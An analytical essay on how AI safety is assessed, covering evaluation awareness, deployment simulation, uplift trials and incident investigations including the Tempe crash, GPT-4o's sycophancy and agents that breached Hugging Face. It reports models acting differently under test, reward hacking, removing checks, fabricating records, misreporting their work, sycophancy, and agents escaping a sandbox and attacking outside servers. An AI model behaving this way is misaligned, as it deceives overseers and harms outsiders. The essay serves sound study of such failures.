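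In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they induced it. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* discusses Anthropic's similar concern that Opus 4.6 might assist misuse more readily in realistic conditions than in tests. Both suggest that tests make models look safer than they are.

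OpenAI's researchers found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looked at six models in a test of whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. They compared the results with similar moments in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures:

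| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Respect for warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | — |

The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. When it guessed correctly that the test concerned warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it dismissed a genuine warning as a trick. Its overall success rate was 46.1%.

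Those figures alone could be misleading, since a weaker model might both guess badly and behave badly, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's right purpose raised the score, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score, both substantially. This is fairly strong evidence that a model's guess about the purpose affects its behaviour, at least on this test. The comparison with real use is weaker evidence, because the test cases only approximately match the real ones and six models are a small sample.

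The conflict with Hobbhahn's account may be smaller than it looks, because a model that suspects a test of honesty will probably act honestly, while a model that misreads a test of caution may be reckless. If so, assessors can't apply the same correction to every test, such as doubling failure rates to allow for models on their best behaviour, and would have to compare each test with real use. The false alarms in the right-hand column also matter, because a model that sometimes mistakes real work for a test may then behave as it would in a test.

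Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested isn't a complete solution either. According to the commentary on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could steer the model to mention tests less often, but this had little effect on awareness that it didn't voice. Developers can instead make tests more realistic, but they have to keep improving them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Realism also carries risks. After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was sensible, but it made testing less realistic because working agents normally have that access.

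The six-model study partly reassured OpenAI because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test's absolute rates were wrong, but its results still helped indicate which models respect warnings more.

### Checking predictions after release

The direct way to find out whether a test predicts a model's behaviour is to record the predictions before release and check them afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader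 to the new model's real conversations.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their predictions before looking at the results. They compared their method with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

- **Direction:** among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts. A coin would get 50%. Including the kinds of misbehaviour that the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation got 84%.
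- **Rate:** predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. A forecast that assumed no change could therefore also do well. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with such a forecast and found it more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. The simulation did better mainly where rates had changed a good deal, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

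The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing what the score is meant to reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With the same error, a forecast for the hospital's 50,000 orders a year would predict less than one bad order when there would actually be about 18. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, including tools that didn't behave realistically. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

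This result supports testing models on ordinary conversations. It also suggests that the usual collections of difficult prompts are a poor way to forecast everyday behaviour. Stress tests serve a different purpose, showing what happens in situations too rare for a sample of ordinary traffic to capture.

Outsiders can try a version of the method without access to a company's records. OpenAI had five of its models rewrite the last reply in roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the failure rates with those in its own traffic. Williams and colleagues describe predictions from such data as weaker but still informative. People use AI differently now, so these older conversations may not provoke the same failures as current ones.

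The hospital could use the same approach by running last year's records through a new version of its assistant, but the grader would have to check for the right thing. A grader that compared each draft with the dosing table would pass every overdose caused by the missing kidney column, both before and after release, and the predictions would look excellent. Using the same grader at both stages makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't reveal errors that the grader misses both times.

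Tests before release can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000. In a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 cases a day. To find rare failures, OpenAI gives AI "auditors" a lot of computing power and lets them alter tasks until a model misbehaves. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. These findings show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur, because the auditors searched for conditions that produce them.

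All of these checks measure only a model's behaviour. No published study appears to compare scores before release with injuries, deaths or financial losses among the people who later used the model. Such a study would be hard to do because serious harm is rare, users and safeguards differ, and researchers would have to establish that the model caused the harm. Without one, evaluators can only infer that a model that misbehaves less often will hurt fewer people. That inference is strong when the misbehaviour is itself the harm, as when an agent deletes a stranger's files, and weak when the harm depends on what a person does with the model's answer.

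### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can change what a company sells. On September 28, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes Astra as a model for ChatGPT and Codex that could do long tasks with little supervision.

GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, according to the *Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which thezvi quotes. It didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

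The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a job was finished. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The new model would have scored better on a test of task completion, perhaps partly because of the same persistence that made it unsafe. OpenAI saw the problem because it scored honesty and scope separately from performance, which is about the closest the record comes to a practical demonstration of why safety needs its own assessment.

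This is only one case, though, and OpenAI gave up fairly little. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and planned to train the same base model further, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on television that the decision was a normal part of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also sets a modest standard. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra took unrequested harmful actions in 29.2% of the AI Security Institute's runs, and OpenAI released it. If each model has only to match the last one, a bad release lowers the standard for the next. A fixed limit on how often an agent may exceed its authority would avoid this, but OpenAI would have to choose and defend the number.

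Decisions like this one also make the tests harder to check. Williams and colleagues could compare predictions with reality only for models that OpenAI released. If companies withhold the models with the worst scores, researchers will have to guess how those models would behave in use.

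## Randomized trials with human users

The hospital could test its assistant on thousands of records and still not know how many bad drafts its doctors miss. That depends on how they use the assistant, such as how carefully they read a draft and whether they still work out the dose themselves. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without an AI system and compare the results. Doctors who volunteer to use an assistant may be more careful than the others, or more rushed. With enough participants, random assignment roughly balances such differences, so any large gap in results is probably due to the system.

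Researchers who study misuse call these experiments uplift trials, and often report a ratio:

uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 2 means people succeed twice as often with AI as without it, and a ratio below 1 means they do worse with AI. The term "uplift" isn't standard. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has also used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

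### Medical advice from a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a trial to test whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

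The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group, the control, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
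| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of the people using models | No significant difference from the people using models |

The odds imply that a little under half of the control group named a relevant condition. People with a chatbot therefore did worse than the control group at identifying the problem, and no better at deciding what to do.

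The transcripts show two reasons why people did not benefit fully from the models' ability. First, when people described the symptoms themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left something out. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, people failed to pass on about half of the correct suggestions. On average, 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were right, compared with 38.7% of those on people's final lists, so people were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The advice could also vary dangerously, as when two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and the model sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

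Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. These results are a reason for caution about Anthropic's advice to have a second model play the user. A simulated user may be adequate for testing whether a model will help with a scam, but it's a poor substitute for a real one when the outcome depends on what a person understands.

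Nobody in the trial was ill, and the researchers counted wrong decisions rather than injuries. The control group chose the right response about as often as the chatbot users, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots would have put these people in more danger. But it shows that a model can perform very well while the person using it gets no safety benefit. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher alone, but it is unclear whether their users would also do better.

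### Novices in a laboratory

In a misuse trial, a finding that AI doesn't help people is good news. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group each person was in.

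The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. This doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

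The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, the most reasonable reading is that these models probably gave novices modest help and probably didn't triple their success rate.

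AI helped much more in a trial without laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But models working alone often did better than novices using them, as in the medical trial. This trial was small, and ten participants alternated between working with and without AI by a fixed rule instead of by chance. Its ratio also measures something different from the laboratory trial's. Even so, an analyst who put 4.16 into a risk model as the uplift for physical work would probably overestimate the danger from models of that generation.

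One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another obstacle was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' conversations, which found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. The estimate of 1.42 may therefore be too low for current models. Measuring the difference would require another trial, because novices given better advice could still fail at the lab work.

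Two newer models came out during the eight-week trial, and the researchers gave the AI group access to both. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the analysis of the conversations followed in November.

### Persuasion as an outcome

In those trials, people had to use the AI's help to do something themselves, and they didn't get the full benefit of its ability. A persuasive model acts on people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a human or an AI model, without being told which. In the first three, the human or model argued for one of ten British policy positions. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

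| Persuader | Average movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI models to the length and speed of human replies, they did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their views more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and they could barely tell when claims were false.

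That experiment also tested a possible safeguard against manipulation, in which the developer limits the length and speed of replies. This wouldn't stop someone who runs their own model.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. The donations were real behaviour, but the stakes were low and the canvassers had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore seems to have little lasting effect, but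 the researchers didn't test repeated conversations.

Giving to charity isn't a harm, and a model that can raise 21 pence for a children's charity may not be able to persuade someone to hand over their savings. But the experiments provide evidence of how real people react, which Anthropic's simulated influence operation couldn't. They also show that developers can measure part of the risk of manipulation before release, even if OpenAI is right that monitoring is better suited to much of it.

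### Harms that are too grave or too rare

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, or let a patient take an overdose to see whether a doctor notices, so they have to use harmless tasks and recruit students or professionals in place of criminals. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One interviewee pointed out that a trial can cover only some of the routes to a harm, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

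Rare harms are difficult for a different reason. Suppose the hospital wants to confirm that its assistant injures 1 patient per 10,000 orders, compared with 1.6 for doctors working without it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of orders needed in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

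This gives about 566,000 orders per group, for a total of nearly 23 years of the hospital's orders. The hospital could instead plant bad drafts in an exercise and count how many the doctors miss. Distinguishing a miss rate of 1 in 10 from 2 in 10 takes only about 200 bad drafts per group, or somewhat more if each doctor reviews several. But doctors who know they're in an exercise may read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

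### Small trials and false reassurance

In an uplift trial, a finding of no significant effect supports releasing the model, so a sample too small to detect a real effect works in the developer's favour. In a drug trial, it mostly hurts the company, which has to prove that the drug works. Uplift trials often have small samples. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 participants in the 16 trials they discussed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study with eight participants that reported no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with five people in each group.

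A trial can also give false reassurance if people in the control group use AI, because the two groups' results become more alike. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that they may do so after hours, or unintentionally through search engines that now include AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and only four of the 76 people in that group reported using any.

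One remedy is to choose the largest tolerable uplift in advance and approve a model only if the top of the interval falls below it. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate would pass with a limit of 3 but not 2. Small trials would usually fail because their intervals would be wide.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistics in these trials should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which would require about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but in a misuse trial, missing a real danger is usually the worse mistake. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for replacing formal hypothesis tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do.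 The step-by-step records and conversations from the larger laboratory trial support part of this argument, since they explained far more than its main result did. But a developer can't determine from a description whether the uplift is below a limit.

### The cost of repeating a trial

Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but repeating a trial requires new participants. Hong and colleagues' volunteers attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. Results also become outdated because people get better at using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected the same group of people to perform differently six months later, even on the same task.

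Repeated trials can mislead too if the comparison keeps changing. Suppose each new model makes people 1.2 times as successful as the one before. Every trial against the previous model would find a small uplift, but after five models people would be about 2.5 times as successful as at the start. OpenAI's framework avoids this in principle by comparing a model with the tools available in about 2021, but it's increasingly hard to recruit trial participants who work as people did then.

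Another interviewee suggested a cheaper design for ordinary products, based on the staged releases that companies often use. The hospital could introduce its assistant one ward at a time, in random order, and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. It would pay little extra and could observe doctors doing their normal work. But any overdoses would happen to real patients, so the managers would first have to decide how many would make them stop the trial.

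## Investigations of accidents and incidents

If the hospital's assistant injured a patient, investigators could reconstruct what happened from the draft, the dosing table, the laboratory results and the doctor's account. They could also ask what the hospital had assessed beforehand and whether anyone had listed the hazard. Investigators have asked these questions about a pedestrian's death, an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and a cyberattack by AI agents that were being tested.

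### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

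| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the woman | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
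| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
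| 0.02 | 39.0 | — | The operator takes the wheel |

The system used an object's label and earlier positions to predict where it would go. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

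The designers also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If preventing a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It sounded no alarm when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared starting 1.2 seconds before impact, applied as abruptly as Uber's later settings allow, would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to between 20 and 25 mph.

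Uber had mapped each test route in detail beforehand, kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, and capped their speed at 45 mph. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Over the previous year and a half, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The company's trainers knew about jaywalkers and used motorized dummies to teach operators to watch for pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. One part of the company was therefore preparing for a hazard that the software's designers had left out of the design. A shared hazard log would have been a simple way to bring it to the designers' attention.

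Nobody in Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of assessing the risk of tests on public roads, and the division had no formal safety plan. It also gave up safeguards one at a time, each for a practical reason. It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Along with the one-second delay in braking, these decisions left a single person as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time that the car was moving. A camera in the car filmed her, but supervisors rarely reviewed such videos.

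Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements to see what its own systems would have done. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, also found that a standard car either avoided a crash dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The NTSB cites research showing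 that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when they are rare, which supports the earlier worry about doctors who come to trust the assistant.

The crash fits the argument for a separate safety assessment well. No attacker was involved, the driving system reported no faults, and the brakes did what the designers intended, so testing the braking against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The classification errors fit the argument less clearly. The system labeled the same woman a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and a good accuracy test might have revealed that unreliability. But the NTSB expected an experimental system to make such errors, and it criticized Uber for having too few safeguards for when they happened. Assessors could find that weakness only by considering the car, the operator and the company together.

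The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It wanted the federal road safety agency to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. It also wanted Arizona to issue testing permits only after experts had reviewed a developer's plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators. By then, Uber had already resumed testing, with two people in each car and Volvo's safety systems switched on. Its new software accounted for jaywalkers and no longer held back emergency braking.

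### The update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

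The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward good answers during training. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the model probably learned to agree more. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with Leveson's ferry, nobody foresaw how individually reasonable decisions would combine.

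OpenAI had tested the updated model on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results, and on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

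No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on AI. The test results were favourable but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial.

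The trial measured whether people liked the model. This is a poor way to judge safety when the harm comes from telling people what they want to hear, though it is a reasonable way to judge a product. The hospital could make the same mistake by asking its doctors which of two versions of the assistant they preferred. They might choose the version that agreed with their first guess at a dose, and that version would be less likely to correct them when they were wrong.

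The update is therefore good evidence that performance tests can't replace a safety assessment. OpenAI already had separate safety tests, but they didn't cover this problem. Tests aimed at malicious users don't show what happens when somebody asks for personal advice in good faith. The update also violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which already discouraged sycophancy. An ordinary conformance test could have caught the problem if anyone had written one. OpenAI gives no figure for people harmed, so the case doesn't show how dangerous the gap in its assessment was.

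OpenAI investigated itself and chose its own remedies. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems such as deception as reasons to block a release. It also promised to block releases on testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good. The new tests will detect only a problem that OpenAI already knows about, but acting on testers' judgement could stop the release of a model with an unfamiliar one, if managers keep that promise when a launch is due.

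### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test at OpenAI. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. It left many of the safeguards in its public products out of this test so that it could measure the models' full ability.

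In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that between July 10 and 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private collections of code. It says that agents later also took control of one of its research clusters, but that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents recognized that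 the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while others refused.

Part of the explanation is that many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others:

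(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

In its first account of the incident, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents spent most of their effort finding out how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so attacking another company did not raise their scores. Because the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, better protection of the answers would not have removed their reason to attack.

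OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, which its July account described as "highly isolated", but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in supporting software. Many of the usual safeguards were switched off, so the company was relying heavily on that isolation. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. It also had no evaluation of how often a model would attack systems outside its task during ExploitGym until it created one afterwards.

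OpenAI also had warnings before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handle the July outage are unaware of how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
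| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents brings down an internal service | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes its security tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flags unusual activity after the attack is over | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs, and connects them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI has since changed how it runs tests and how it trains models:

- It is moving risky work into more isolated environments, designed so that one breach doesn't by itself open a route to the internet.
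- It monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, whenever the model uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- In training, it rewards agents for recognizing a broken task and then asking for help or stopping, and it is teaching them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

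METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own safeguards and remedies. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would fix the causes.

METR was much less independent than the NTSB. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledges that, while writing and editing the report, it considered that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. Still, OpenAI gave the team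 more than a thousand complete transcripts, and METR corrected the company's early account of the motive.

Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed similar problems on July 30. Its models had breached three real organizations during security tests that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents dated back to April.

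### Poor security practice as an explanation

The agent incidents support a separate safety assessment less clearly. They were safety failures whether one distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm or by intent, because the agents harmed outsiders and nobody had told them to. But the safeguard that failed was a security control. If OpenAI's test environment had contained the agents, Hugging Face would have been unharmed, even if the agents had behaved just as badly inside it.

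On one view, these incidents show only that AI companies configured their tests badly and neglected ordinary security practice. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a security firm's commentary, identifies significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. There is plenty of support for this view, since many of OpenAI's research programs shared the same login details, the company didn't connect the warnings it received, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. A company with these problems could reasonably start by hiring more security engineers.

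Better configuration wouldn't have been enough, however, because nobody can configure a system against a particular flaw they don't know about. The agents' behaviour also mattered. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the technical report, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

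As OpenAI describes them, the controls on the test environment addressed network risks such as uncontrolled traffic and connections to prohibited destinations. A safety assessor doing a hazard analysis would have started by asking who could be hurt if the controls failed. The assessor would also have asked what might lead an agent to test the controls, and so considered the unsolvable tasks. Asking what would stop the agent if it got past the controls would have shown the assessor how little else OpenAI had in place, much as Uber had left one distracted operator to prevent a crash.

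As with the hospital's overdoses, the likelihood would depend on the unit. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one would succeed would be:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

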